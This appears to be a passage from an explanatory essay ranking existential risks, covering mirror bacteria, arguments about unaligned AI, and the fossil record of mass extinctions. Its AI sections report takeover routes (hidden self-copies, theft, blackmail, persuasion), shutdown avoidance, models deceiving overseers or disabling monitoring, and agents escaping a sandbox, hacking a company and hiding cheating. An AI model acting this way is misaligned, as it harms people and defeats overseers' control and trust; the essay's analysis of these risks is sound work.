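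The dozens of scientists who warned about mirror bacteria feared that immune systems might fail to recognise the organisms and that the microbes and viruses that normally keep bacteria in check might not affect them. Adamala and Glass, two synthetic biologists who signed the warning, made the case in *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*. Several signatories had once hoped to create such organisms, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. The signatories thought the ability to make one was at least a decade away.

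The danger would extend beyond people. In The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth*, the microbiologist David Relman describes possible "widespread extinctions and major changes to habitats and food chains". The argument about isolated groups is also weaker here, because a bacterium living in the wider environment could reach an island without an infected traveller, and if it killed crops, people could starve without ever catching it. In *The Four Pillars*, Snyder-Beattie (writing as ASB, 2025) thinks that in the worst case the bacterium could spread worldwide within months and pose an existential risk, especially if the response were inadequate.

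Other scientists think the warning overstates the danger. AAI (2025), the American immunologists' association, reported a complaint from one researcher, Perrin, that the warning covered too little about how the immune system might respond and the many drugs that might help. British scientific advisers noted that the reversed structure might help the bacterium escape immunity but might also make it harder for it to infect ordinary cells, according to kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни*. A sceptical presentation to the National Academies, the main scientific advisory body in the United States, described the probability of a catastrophe as "likely much lower" than the warning's supporters had argued, and called for much more research before anyone considered a moratorium. Nobody can test the central claim directly without making such a bacterium.

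Much of the argument in 2025 and 2026 has been about where to stop research on mirror life. Mirror-image molecules could make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. In a *Nature* commentary that *Mirror Life* (2025) discusses, the chemist Ting Zhu asked whether research on these molecules should stop too. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed starting with an international code of conduct and voluntary promises not to create mirror bacteria, then regulating the key technologies after more discussion. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that several American funders have already said they won't pay for attempts to create mirror life.

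Ord published his 1 in 30 estimate four years before the warning, so it can't have rested on this analysis. Someone who already allowed for unknown biological dangers might say that scientists have now found one, much as they found nuclear winter decades after the first nuclear weapons. A table of hazards would list mirror bacteria under engineered pathogens because people would have made them, but many of the deaths might come from failed harvests and collapsing ecosystems. In that case, ecological collapse would be the direct cause of extinction.

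## Why is AI placed highest?

Ord's estimate of 1 in 10 for unaligned AI is three times his figure for engineered pandemics and a hundred times his figure for climate change. No AI system has caused a disaster on anything like this scale, so the estimate rests on an argument about what future systems might do. *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (2020), an extract from *The Precipice* printed in the magazine Nautilus, gives Ord's version of the argument. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote for the American grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, sets out a more detailed version and gives his probability that the whole argument holds.

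### The argument from loss of control

Both versions come down to four premises:

1. People may build AI systems that are more capable than they are.
2. The goals of those systems may differ from what people want.
3. The systems could gain control over humanity and keep it.
4. The loss of control would be permanent, and would destroy most of humanity's potential.

The AI systems that worry Carlsmith would outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion, but not necessarily at every task. They would also make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough to work out what they would gain from more computing power or from stopping people switching them off. He thinks there is about a 65% chance that building such systems will be possible and affordable by 2070.

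Human brains have physical limits that computers don't share, which is one reason to expect machines to overtake people. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, while a computer chip can run at 2 billion cycles a second, and a supercomputer can fill a warehouse. These differences suggest that human ability isn't the upper limit, though speed and size alone don't make a machine intelligent.

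Developers can train an AI system by rewarding some results and not others. Ord argues that human values are too complicated to write down as a list of things to reward, and that nobody can yet infer them fully from how people behave. The goals of a system trained this way would therefore not fully match what people want. Some developers will also care more about profit or winning wars than about matching human values.

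With almost any goal, a system that can plan also has a reason to gain resources and avoid being switched off. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it is switched off. Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer, objects that people's survival instinct is programmed into their brains, and that there is no reason to build the same drive into robots. In Russell's example, though, a goal and some foresight are enough, without any instinct. The example does assume that the robot puts fetching the coffee above obeying an order to stop, and researchers are trying to build systems without that priority.

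Testing may not show whether developers have succeeded. Carlsmith points out that penalising a system for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies that developers can detect.

Ord thinks an AI could take over without robots, because Hitler and Stalin gained their power largely by using words to persuade other people to fight. In one possible route he describes, a system gets onto the internet and hides thousands of copies of itself on poorly secured computers. It then takes over millions more machines, steals money from bank accounts accessible from them, and pays or blackmails people to work for it. Human criminals have already done all of these things. The system would then have to turn these resources into control of the world, perhaps by improving its own intelligence, developing new weapons or manipulating the leaders of major powers.

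That last step is by far the hardest to believe. Carlsmith doesn't think systems that seek power would necessarily get it, and he describes many obstacles. Research and manufacturing need laboratories and factories, which are hard to hide. A system that outperforms the best individual worker might still lose to large organisations with good technology. The defenders would have their own AI by then, and several misaligned systems might get in each other's way.

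**Permanence.** Ord compares humanity's position with that of chimpanzees, whose future depends on human choices because humans are more intelligent, and who have no prospect of taking back control. Carlsmith finds the comparison suggestive but "far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet have never controlled what happens to mice. People can also shape the systems they build, whereas chimpanzees had no say in how humans evolved.

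In 2021 Carlsmith estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later he raised it to more than 10%. He divides the argument into six premises, and the probability he gives each one assumes that the earlier ones are true. He gives the first premise 65%, so the other five must average about 60% to produce 5% overall. If they averaged 69%, the total would be 10%, and if they averaged 40%, it would be 0.7%. People who disagree only moderately about each premise can therefore reach very different estimates, and Carlsmith himself calls his own "highly-unstable".

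### Why AI differs from the other hazards

A hostile AI could deliberately seek out the last survivors, which most disasters can't do. Carlsmith gives the example of nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up and contain but isn't trying to spread. Viruses are a closer comparison because evolution has shaped them to copy themselves, but a virus can't plan how to find a village that has closed its roads. A hostile AI that controlled satellites, drones or human agents could search for that village and try again if its first attempt failed. This difference may be why superforecasters in the 2022 tournament thought an AI catastrophe much more likely than an engineered pandemic to end in extinction.

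AI could also cause an existential catastrophe without killing anyone. Under Ord's definition, humanity's permanent loss of control over its future would count if it destroyed most of humanity's potential. This loss of control wouldn't require a single AI to rule the world. Carlsmith observes that chimpanzees are powerless even though no single human governs the world, and people could be in the same position among many competing AI systems.

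Climate change could also end humanity's potential without causing extinction, if civilisation collapsed and never recovered. But survivors of a climate disaster would have no opponent working to stop them from rebuilding.

Ord's 1 in 10 therefore does not mean a 10% chance that everyone dies. People who work on AI often give a "p(doom)", their personal estimate of the chance of disaster. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that some of them mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation. Comparing one person's p(doom) with another's, or with an estimate of the chance of extinction from climate change, can easily mean comparing different events.

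### Could AI kill everyone?

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute known for its work on nuclear strategy, studied the narrower question of extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. He worked with an engineer and a mathematician. Their hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They then tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone by using nuclear weapons, pathogens or climate change, not whether it would try.

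They concluded that some people would probably survive even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. The fires would produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland.

The team considered pathogens a plausible threat. They thought someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone infected, and that an AI could spread it around the world quickly. The AI would still have to infect or kill the communities that isolated themselves, because even a few thousand survivors might be enough for the species to recover.

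The team thinks that speeding up ordinary climate change would not cause extinction, because people could move as far as the poles. But some greenhouse gases are much stronger than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer says that releasing a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the world's annual plastic production, would make all of Earth uninhabitable.

This result supports the low ranking of environmental degradation. The team found that heat could drive humans extinct, but only if someone produced these gases on purpose and hid the work from international monitors. Vermeer says that none of the extinction scenarios could happen by accident.

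The team decided that an AI would need all four of the following to succeed:

- a goal of causing human extinction
- control of the physical systems involved, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough
- the ability to keep going without people, because it would have to finish the job after society collapsed

The conclusion was that extinction would be very hard to cause but not impossible. Vermeer thinks it plausible that someone could create an AI with all four capabilities needed to cause it, perhaps unintentionally. He opposes halting AI development because people value its benefits and the danger is so uncertain. He does support AI safety research, cuts to nuclear arsenals and restrictions on the worst greenhouse gases.

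The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on these dangers, replied in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. It objects that a system more intelligent than its investigators might use methods they hadn't thought of. It also argues that those who take power seldom do so by killing all their subjects. The Netherlands, with 9 million inhabitants, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people. An AI that had gained control in a similar way could later cause extinction by any means and at any pace it chose.

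A reader complained that this unfairly changed the question, since RAND had deliberately studied only ways to kill everyone. The two sides are answering different questions, and the Observatory's is closer to the one in Ord's table. But its example is weaker than it looks, because the Dutch surrendered to an army that had already invaded, and other countries' armies drove it out five years later. The surrender shows that conquerors can gain control while killing very few people, but an existential catastrophe would require them to keep it forever. An AI in control also wouldn't necessarily want everyone dead. If it still depended on people to run its power stations and chip factories, it would have a strong reason to keep them alive.

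### What language models and racing changed

Ord made his estimate in *The Precipice* before ChatGPT was released, when the leading AI systems learned to play games such as Go by trial and error, getting better at defeating an opponent. It was easy to imagine a more powerful system treating people as the opponent. It was also unclear how anyone could teach such a system about human values, because it had learned only the game.

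Language models learn mainly by predicting human writing. In his 2024 revision, Ord pointed out that they are not naturally agents, or systems that act in the world to achieve goals. The scenario he had focused on therefore no longer applied directly. He hoped that laboratories might use powerful non-agent systems to help make agents safe, or that governments might ban advanced agents and keep the benefits of other systems. Because language models are also trained on enormous amounts of writing about human morality, he thought the problem was now how to make them care about ethics, rather than how to give them enough information about it.

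Ord also suggested that language models might stop improving at around the level of the best people, because they are trained on text that people wrote. They might cover more subjects than any person and write faster, but not surpass the leading expert in each subject. Improving beyond that level would need a different kind of training, and progress might then be slower.

Ord was more worried about competition. Building these models takes so much computing power that formerly cautious laboratories had come to depend on very large companies, which wanted products quickly. In 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot that threatened to take revenge on a journalist who had criticised it and to kill a researcher. Ord thinks it was imitating a vengeful character rather than seeking revenge. Google responded to Microsoft by merging its two AI laboratories and immediately putting new models into products.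 Ord feared that the race would lead to riskier releases, weaken regulation and make it harder for a laboratory to stop if its systems became too dangerous.

Governments had meanwhile begun to take the risk seriously, and Britain and the United States had each set up an AI safety institute. Ord called the overall change "mixed" and gave no new number, saying none of his estimates had moved very far.

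Some of his reasons for finding language models reassuring have since weakened. Developers have turned the models into agents, as he expected they could, and trial-and-error training is now an important part of improving them. A general plateau at the human level also looks less likely, since language models have outscored leading virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told Axios that models were "getting superhuman in many of their capabilities". Altman has an obvious interest in people believing this, and doing well on a test takes far less ability than running a government or winning a war.

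### Is AI a normal technology?

Perhaps the best-known case against a high ranking is *AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025). They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the word doesn't mean unimportant. They reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species that might become vastly more intelligent than people and escape their control.

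Part of their argument is that inventions change the world slowly. A laboratory may produce a new model, but companies then have to build useful products around it, and other people have to learn to use them and reorganise their work. In his slides for a talk on the essay, Narayanan stresses the large gap between models and products. If they are right that change is slow, there should be time to notice problems and fix them.

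*AI as Normal Technology* also distinguishes capability from power, arguing that people became powerful mostly by using tools and that AI will be one of those tools. On this view, developers can keep control of an AI system without first perfecting its goals. They can use audits, monitoring and automatic cut-offs, and give each system no more access than it needs. A system could then be extremely capable and still have no way to take over.

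The AI Futures Project, whose researchers wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, disagrees with nearly all of this. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that advanced AI would spread quickly, that progress has no strict speed limit, and that controlling a system is not enough if its goals are wrong. In the scenario, according to dkalish's *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, the United States and China create special economic zones to remove some of the usual obstacles, because each fears falling behind.

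Slow adoption by hospitals or schools is only partly relevant to loss of control. An AI trying to seize power would not wait for them to adopt it, and the first one able to try would probably already be running inside an AI company. But adoption affects how much an AI could take over. If people still run most factories, power grids and weapons by hand, an AI needs many more of them to cooperate, which is one of the obstacles Carlsmith describes.

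*AI Is Not Normal Technology* accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether work will be unrecognisable by 2035, but argues that some of their predictions about AI forecasting and persuasion have failed or soon will. Persuasion matters here because the way Ord describes AI gaining power depends on getting people to help. An AI would still need more than persuasive skill to win the lasting cooperation of armies and governments.

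Even researchers worried about AI don't agree on how it would go wrong. Russell, Kahneman and colleagues (2023) warn of an irreversible loss of human control but acknowledge a lack of consensus about how such extreme risks would arise. This disagreement makes a precise estimate hard to justify, but it is not evidence that the risk is small.

A sceptic could keep Carlsmith's 65% probability that people can build such systems and still bring AI down to the 0.1% risk that Ord gives climate change. Giving each of the other five premises about 27% would be enough, as would giving four of them 60% and the fifth about 1%. Someone convinced by Narayanan and Kapoor might well give 1% to the premise that AI systems would go on to disempower all of humanity. The high ranking therefore requires that no premise be very unlikely, though it doesn't require confidence in every premise.

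### The evidence from 2026

There is now more direct evidence on some of these premises than Ord or Carlsmith had. AI agents can complete long programming tasks with little supervision, and the companies that build them use them heavily to develop the next ones. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its employees could write eight times as much code as in 2024 with the help of its model Claude, though it said the true speed-up was almost certainly lower. AI companies also say their systems are leading a growing share of their research. However, these companies are measuring their own products, and people still set the priorities.

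Better AI could speed up AI research, which makes it more likely that people will build systems more capable than themselves, perhaps soon. The economist Robin Hanson doubts that this process could produce a sudden leap in AI capabilities, because one system would have to become vastly better at improving software than the rest of the world combined. Even much more gradual progress could leave governments little time to prepare.

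The evidence on AI systems' goals comes from experiments and a real attack. In December 2024, Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reported that in 0.3% to 10% of cases, leading models deceived their overseers, turned off monitoring or tried to copy themselves elsewhere. Some of these situations were contrived. Between May and July 2026, OpenAI tested agents in an isolated software environment. Some found unexpected ways to communicate, worked together and reached the internet. Agents then hacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI realised what had happened only afterwards.

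The attack shows that agents can do serious things their developers never authorised, but it is weaker evidence that they seek power. Some tasks were impossible to complete without cheating, and some agents cheated and tried to hide it. This looks more like trying to pass a badly designed test than planning to gain lasting control. Carlsmith thinks this difference matters because a system that doesn't try to keep power can do only as much harm as its existing access allows, and people can stop it once they notice.

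The agents also completed the opening steps of Ord's route by getting onto the internet and breaking into other people's computers. Ord wrote in 2020 that no system then in existence could do this. The agents did not go on to gain large numbers of paid helpers, let alone control of a country. The incident counts against relying on isolation alone to control AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor recommend combining several kinds of protection, and the failure of one doesn't show that all of them would fail.

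In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a leading safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans in the next ten years at more than 10%, though he described the risk from existing models as low. His estimate is far more pessimistic than Ord's 10%, which covers a century and includes outcomes that people survive. Hubinger knows these systems well, but his estimate is a personal judgement, and Axios is right that there is no scientific way to work out the odds.

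Carlsmith predicted that weaker systems might break out of contained environments or get unauthorised access to resources, events he called "warning shots". He hoped they would come early, while people could still correct the systems easily, but doubted they would be enough. Developers might fix the behaviour and miss its cause. More capable systems might learn to avoid the actions that people detect, so the warnings would stop while the danger remained. A company that understood the danger might also carry on because its competitors had not stopped.

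He cites climate change as a warning that failed. A scientist first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, and a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s, but emissions kept rising for decades afterwards. But he also notes that nuclear accidents led several countries to use much less nuclear power, and he thinks a frightening enough AI failure could lead to worldwide bans. Nothing that happened in 2026 shows whether a loss of control would be permanent, because people could still investigate the agents and change how they used them.

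## What has driven species extinct in the past?

Environmental change has driven a great many species extinct, while AI and engineered pathogens have, as far as anyone knows, driven none extinct. This is why some critics think the usual ranking should be reversed. The evidence for past extinctions comes from fossils hundreds of millions of years old, the bones of ice-age mammals and written records from the last 500 years. The causes differ considerably between these periods.

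### The five mass extinctions

Species die out all the time. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, an essay that uses past disasters to judge future ones, puts the average rate at roughly one extinction per species every million years. A mass extinction is a geologically short interval in which about three quarters or more of species disappear. Palaeontologists usually count five mass extinctions.

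The species losses and durations in the table come from Anthony Barnosky and colleagues, who compared past and present extinctions in *Has the Earth's sixth mass extinction already arrived?* (2011). Song, Kemp and colleagues (2021) estimated the temperature changes in *Thresholds of temperature change for mass extinctions*. (This Kemp is the geologist David Kemp, not Luke Kemp.)

| Extinction | Million years ago | Species lost | Duration | Temperature change | Proposed drivers |
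|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-Ordovician | 443 | 86% | 1.9 to 3.3 million years | 8.4 °C cooling | Glaciation and falling seas, possibly eruptions |
| Late Devonian | 372 to 359 | 75% | 2 to 29 million years | 5.2 °C cooling | Cooling and loss of oxygen in the sea, possibly eruptions or the spread of land plants |
| End-Permian | 252 | 96% | 160,000 to 2.8 million years | More than 10 °C warming | Eruptions in Siberia |
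| End-Triassic | 201 | 80% | 600,000 to 8.3 million years | 7.4 °C warming | Eruptions around the future Atlantic |
| End-Cretaceous | 66 | 76% | Less than a year to 2.5 million years | 5.2 °C cooling | Asteroid impact, possibly with eruptions in India |

Most of these figures describe marine animals, because shells fossilise well. Palaeontologists count the genera that vanished (a genus is a group of closely related species) and use that count to estimate how many species were lost. In the Ordovician event, the loss of 57% of genera implies that about 86% of species died out. The ranges for duration are wide mainly because old rocks are hard to date. Better dating has since shortened the estimate for the end-Permian extinction to about 60,000 years.

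The count of five mass extinctions is partly a convention. *Forty years later* (2023), a review of the list, finds that the five are not statistically distinct from other extinctions. *A Sixth Mass Extinction?* (2024) mentions a count of up to 64 possible events.

Algeo and Shen (2023), in *Theory and classification of mass extinction causation*, distinguish the trigger of a mass extinction from the environmental changes it sets off, which on their account caused most of the deaths in all five major mass extinctions. They see a strong case that impacts from space, enormous volcanic eruptions and the evolution of new kinds of life each triggered at least one of the five.

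Volcanic eruptions are the most commonly proposed cause. *Mercury spikes suggest volcanic driver of the Ordovician-Silurian mass extinction* (2017) reports that giant eruptions closely coincided with all of the five major mass extinctions except the Ordovician. Even for the Ordovician, rocks in southern China contain mercury that seems to have come from volcanoes. The case for the Late Devonian is weaker. *Role of volcanism and impact heating in mass extinction climate shifts* (2024) links it to eruptions that cooled the climate, but according to *Warming, thresholds and extinctions* (Raia, Castiglione and colleagues, 2026), it had no volcanism or warming comparable to that of the end-Permian.

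### How the end-Permian extinction unfolded

The end-Permian extinction was the worst of the five, and researchers understand its course fairly well. The main steps were probably these:

1. Magma flooded a vast area of Siberia and baked the rocks it passed through. Limestone, oil and gas give off large amounts of carbon dioxide when something heats them to between 700 and 1,100 °C.
2. Carbon dioxide in the air rose to perhaps 4,000 ppm, about ten times today's level. The eruptions also released methane and sulphur dioxide.
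3. The extra greenhouse gases warmed the world by more than 10 °C.
4. The sea absorbed some of the carbon dioxide and became more acidic, which made it harder for animals to build shells.
5. The sea also lost oxygen, because warm water holds less of it and weaker currents carried less to the depths. Animals need more oxygen when they are warmer, so many of them suffocated.

On land, plants died back over wide areas, wildfires increased and soil washed away. This damage began before the main losses at sea. In *Extinction magnitude of animals in the near future*, Kaiho (2022) estimates that 97% of species on land and 80% in the sea died out, but Raia and colleagues say that land animals suffered less than marine ones. Fossils from land are much patchier, so the disagreement may be hard to settle.

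Heat, acid and lack of oxygen occurred together in several other extinctions, including the end-Triassic one, but not always in the same order. Raia and colleagues point out that parts of the sea did not lose all their oxygen until 200,000 to 250,000 years after the end-Triassic extinction, early in the Jurassic period, so the total loss of oxygen can't have killed most of the animals.

### The temperature threshold

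Song and colleagues tried to find out how much the temperature has to change before a mass extinction follows. They divided the period from about 450 to 15 million years ago into 45 intervals of roughly 10 million years. For each interval, they estimated the largest change in sea temperature, mostly from oxygen isotopes in fossils, and calculated an extinction rate from a database of 850,840 fossil finds.

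Larger temperature changes coincided with more extinction. The rank correlation between them, which would be 1 if they always rose together, was 0.63, and 0.54 without the five mass extinctions. All five, and no other intervals, involved a change of about 5.2 °C or more, up or down, at a rate of over 10 °C per million years.

Song and colleagues give an error range for each event but none for the 5.2 °C threshold. That figure is the smallest of the five temperature changes, so a small error in one or two estimates would change it. It also comes from two episodes of cooling, one of which followed an asteroid impact. The smallest warming that accompanied any of the five events was 7.4 °C.

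A further problem is that these temperatures describe the sea surface in the tropics and subtropics, which usually warms less than the world as a whole. Song and colleagues nevertheless compare their threshold with average global warming, and on that basis they expect the highest-emission scenario to reach it by about 2100. (That scenario now looks unlikely, as the section on climate change explained.)

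The Paleocene-Eocene Thermal Maximum, a burst of warming about 56 million years ago, suggests how much it matters whether a 5.2 °C threshold for mass extinction refers to the sea surface or the whole globe. The sea surface warmed by 4 to 5 °C, which Kaiho converts to 6.5 °C of global warming. By the same ratio, 5.2 °C at the sea surface would be about 7.5 °C globally. The warming killed 30% to 50% of the species in one group of tiny seabed organisms but caused no mass extinction. This would be a serious exception to a threshold of 5.2 °C of global warming, but it fits one of 7.5 °C.

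The rate threshold of 10 °C per million years is even harder to apply to the present, because the ancient rates are averages over at least tens of thousands of years and hide any short bursts. Recent warming of 1.4 °C in about 150 years works out at more than 9,000 °C per million years, but that rate is measured over a much shorter period. Raia and colleagues make a fairer comparison with the Paleocene-Eocene warming, and think today's warming is about ten times as fast.

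They also think a mass extinction would now take less warming than it once did, especially on land, because people have destroyed habitats and broken up the routes animals could use to move somewhere cooler. This is plausible, but nobody has measured how much less warming it would take.

### The carbon threshold

Rothman (2017), in *Thresholds of catastrophe in the Earth system*, studied carbon instead of temperature. He used carbon isotopes in rocks to estimate how much carbon entered the sea, and how fast, during 31 disturbances of the carbon cycle over the last 542 million years.

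He proposed that a slow disturbance leads to mass extinction if carbon enters the sea too fast, while for a quick one only the total amount matters. The dividing line between slow and quick today is about 10,000 years, roughly how long the sea takes to reverse a change in its acidity. For slow disturbances, he set the limit at an extra flow of carbon equal to 23% (give or take 7 percentage points) of the normal flow into the sea. That is the share normally buried in rock as the remains of living things. Stopping all of this burial would raise the flow by at most that much, so a larger rise needs some unusual source.

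He then used this limit to find the critical amount for a quick disturbance. The normal flow would take about 140,000 years to replace all the carbon in the sea, and he assumed that the extra flow grows steadily from nothing, which halves the total. The critical fraction is therefore:

**0.23 × 10,000 ÷ (2 × 140,000) ≈ 0.0082**

The sea holds about 38,000 billion tonnes of carbon, so the critical amount is about 310 billion tonnes. Rothman gives a margin of 155 billion tonnes either side, but he assumed this 50% figure as a guide and did not calculate it.

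By 2017 people had added about 155 billion tonnes of carbon to the sea, which is the bottom of Rothman's range. MIT News' *Mathematics predicts a sixth mass extinction* reports projections for 2100 of 300 to more than 500 billion tonnes, depending on emissions. Rothman told MIT News that the consequences of crossing the threshold would take about 10,000 years to play out.

Past disturbances fit Rothman's rule only loosely. Eight of the 31 were clearly above the critical rate, but only four of those were mass extinctions. The fifth mass extinction, the Late Devonian, was far below it. Rothman suggests that methane might have caused the other four disturbances above the rate, in which case he has overestimated their size. He also suggests that the Late Devonian may have been a decline in the appearance of new species instead of a true extinction. Both explanations could be right, but the pattern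 depends on them. Extending the rule from slow disturbances to a single century of emissions is also a hypothesis, as he says.

*Transitions between persistent climate–carbon regimes coincide with elevated Phanerozoic biosphere vulnerability* (2026) explores the idea that the damage from a shock depends on the state of the climate and carbon cycle when it arrives, as well as on its size. If so, there may be no fixed threshold, and the same amount of carbon could be fairly harmless at one time and catastrophic at another.

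### The large mammals of the ice age

Between about 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, many of the world's largest mammals disappeared, including mammoths and mastodons. The losses were heaviest in the Americas and Australia and lightest in Africa. *The past and future human impact on mammalian diversity* (2020) counts at least 351 mammal species lost in the last 126,000 years, all but 80 of them before 1500. That is roughly 6% of mammal species, since about 5,700 are still alive. The essay on historical catastrophes says that about 34% of all mammals died out in this period, which is hard to reconcile with that count. *Forty years later* does not class these losses as a mass extinction, because they affected only one major group of animals.

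Paul Koch and Anthony Barnosky reviewed the competing explanations in 2006. According to the essay, they concluded that people set off the extinctions in many parts of the world, by hunting and perhaps by altering habitats and competing for food. Climate change influenced when and where species vanished, and perhaps how many. The balance varied by region:

- In Australia and on most islands, people caused almost all of the losses.
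- In North America, people were the main cause and climate change made things worse.
- In northern Europe and Asia, climate change caused most of the losses.

Koch and Barnosky thought it very unlikely that so many large, slow-breeding animals would have died out without people. Some species might have lasted longer if the climate had not changed.

Even light hunting can kill slow-breeding animals faster than they reproduce. Most predators become scarcer when their prey does, which gives the prey time to recover. But people eat many kinds of food, so they could keep hunting a species until none were left. Animals in Africa had evolved alongside people for much longer, which may be why more of them survived.

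Raia and colleagues broadly agree that climate alone can't explain the extinctions, which happened at different times in different places and often followed the arrival of people. They also describe cases where climate probably contributed. In South America, forest replaced cold grassland as the climate warmed, and grazing animals such as the horse *Hippidion* disappeared locally. Where people arrived while the climate was changing rapidly, it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

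### Other human species

Several other human species have died out too, most recently the Neanderthals, about 40,000 years ago. Raia and colleagues suggest that sudden cooling may have helped cause some of these extinctions. It would have shrunk the area with a suitable climate, split the survivors into isolated groups and increased competition between human species.

The evidence that cold spells drove human species extinct is thin. Most of these species left few well-dated fossils, so it is hard to know whether the last of them died during a cold spell. Neanderthals disappeared soon after modern humans spread through Europe, and cooling, competition and interbreeding could all have contributed.

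Raia and colleagues also write that our species almost vanished after the Toba eruption 74,000 years ago, and the essay on historical catastrophes repeats an estimate that 97% of people died. Many researchers once took this idea seriously, but Chad Yost and colleagues published evidence in 2018 that makes it unlikely.

### The last 500 years

Kristen Saban and John Wiens studied 912 plant and animal species that have died out in the last 500 years, using data on almost 2 million species. Stolte (2025) describes their results in *Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups, study shows*.

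Most of the lost species lived only on islands. *Emergent patterns of island biodiversity* (Matthews, 2026) similarly reports that island species make up about 75% of documented global extinctions. Invasive species were the most common cause of extinction on islands. People brought rats, pigs and goats, which ate the native animals and plants or competed with them. On continents, most of the losses were in fresh water, and the main cause was habitat destruction.

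Saban and Wiens found no evidence that climate change had increased extinctions over the last 200 years. Wiens warns against taking much comfort from this, because the threats are changing. Most of the species now in danger live on the mainland and are losing their habitat, and past extinctions poorly predict which groups are at risk today. Most of the warming is also recent, and a species can decline for decades before it goes extinct.

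Infectious disease contributed to 3.7% of the extinctions known from 1500 to 2008, according to a 2009 review by Katherine Smith and colleagues. The best-documented case among mammals is Maclear's rat, which lived only on Christmas Island in the Indian Ocean. Ships brought black rats carrying a parasite in about 1899, and the native rat was gone within a few years. In 2008 Kelly Wyatt and colleagues reported finding the parasite's DNA in museum specimens collected after the black rats arrived, but not in earlier ones. Because an invasive species brought the disease, the extinction could count as a case of either cause. The 3.7% figure probably misses some cases, since nobody examines the last members of most species for disease.

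### Is a sixth mass extinction under way?

Ceballos, Ehrlich and colleagues argue in *Accelerated modern human–induced species losses* (2015) that a sixth mass extinction is beginning. They compared recent vertebrate losses with a deliberately high estimate of the normal rate, two extinctions per 10,000 species per century, and found that the rate over the last century was up to 100 times higher. Barnosky and colleagues had concluded in 2011 that losses could match those of the five earlier mass extinctions within a few centuries if people did nothing about threats to species.

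Wiens and Saban (2025), in *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated*, dispute the related claim that genera are going extinct faster and faster and that this endangers human survival. They say the claim came from a study of land vertebrates, which make up less than 2% of living species. They found that 102 genera had gone extinct across all plants and animals in 500 years, mostly mammals and birds.

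Saban and Wiens found that extinctions of plants, land vertebrates and arthropods (the group that includes insects) peaked about 100 years ago. Wiens attributes the decline since then partly to conservation. Another possible reason is that many of the most vulnerable island species had already gone extinct.

The time it would take to lose three quarters of species at recent rates depends heavily on the group chosen. Over the last 500 years, 912 of almost 2 million species have died out, and at that average rate, losing three quarters would take about 800,000 years. Mammals have lost 80 of about 5,800 species since 1500, and at that rate they would take about 28,000 years. Both periods are shorter than some of the estimated durations in the table of mass extinctions, although new species would also evolve over such a long time.

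The count of 912 is certainly too low, because biologists have never examined most small animals. *Circling the drain* (2022) reports that fewer than 700 vertebrate species have been recorded as extinct, or extinct in the wild, in 520 years, but says many more species, especially small invertebrates, must have vanished unnoticed. Estimates of the total loss so far therefore vary widely. Kaiho estimates that about 1% of land species and almost no marine species have gone extinct, while Raia and colleagues cite work suggesting that as much as 10% of all species may have died out in the last 500 years. Even 10% is far below the 75% that defines a mass extinction, so the dispute is mostly about how fast species are disappearing and whether that will continue.

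Kaiho tried to forecast how many species will eventually be lost by comparing expected warming, pollution and deforestation with the conditions in past extinctions. Without a nuclear war, he predicts that 12% to 14% of animal species will die out in the most likely case and 23% to 33% in the worst case. A major nuclear war would raise the worst case to between 43% and 51%, still below his 60% threshold for a major mass extinction. The real uncertainty is much wider than these ranges, because he had only a handful of ancient extinctions to compare with the present.

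## Does the record of extinctions reverse the ranking for humans?

Critics who want to put environmental degradation at the top of the ranking can build a simple argument on the history of extinctions:

1. Environmental change played a part in all five of the major mass extinctions and in many smaller losses.
2. Disease has rarely been the main cause of an extinction, and AI has never caused one.
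3. The things that drove other species extinct are the best guide to what might drive humans extinct.
4. Environmental degradation should therefore rank above engineered pathogens and AI.

The facts in this argument are broadly right. The difficulty is the step from other species to people.

### Can AI do what rats and hunters did?

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, a 2023 article in the magazine Noema, make the part of the argument that concerns AI. All four are AI researchers, and one is a vice president at Google. They say that changes to the environment generally cause extinctions, and that when one species does wipe out another, it does so in one of three ways:

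- It competes with the other species for resources.
- It hunts or over-consumes the other species.
- It alters the climate or the other species' habitat until that species can't survive.

They think none of these fits AI "as it stands". People provide AI systems with chips, electricity and networks, so AI isn't competing with humans and can't maintain itself without them. It can't physically hunt anyone. Its effect on the climate depends on how many data centres people build and how they power them.

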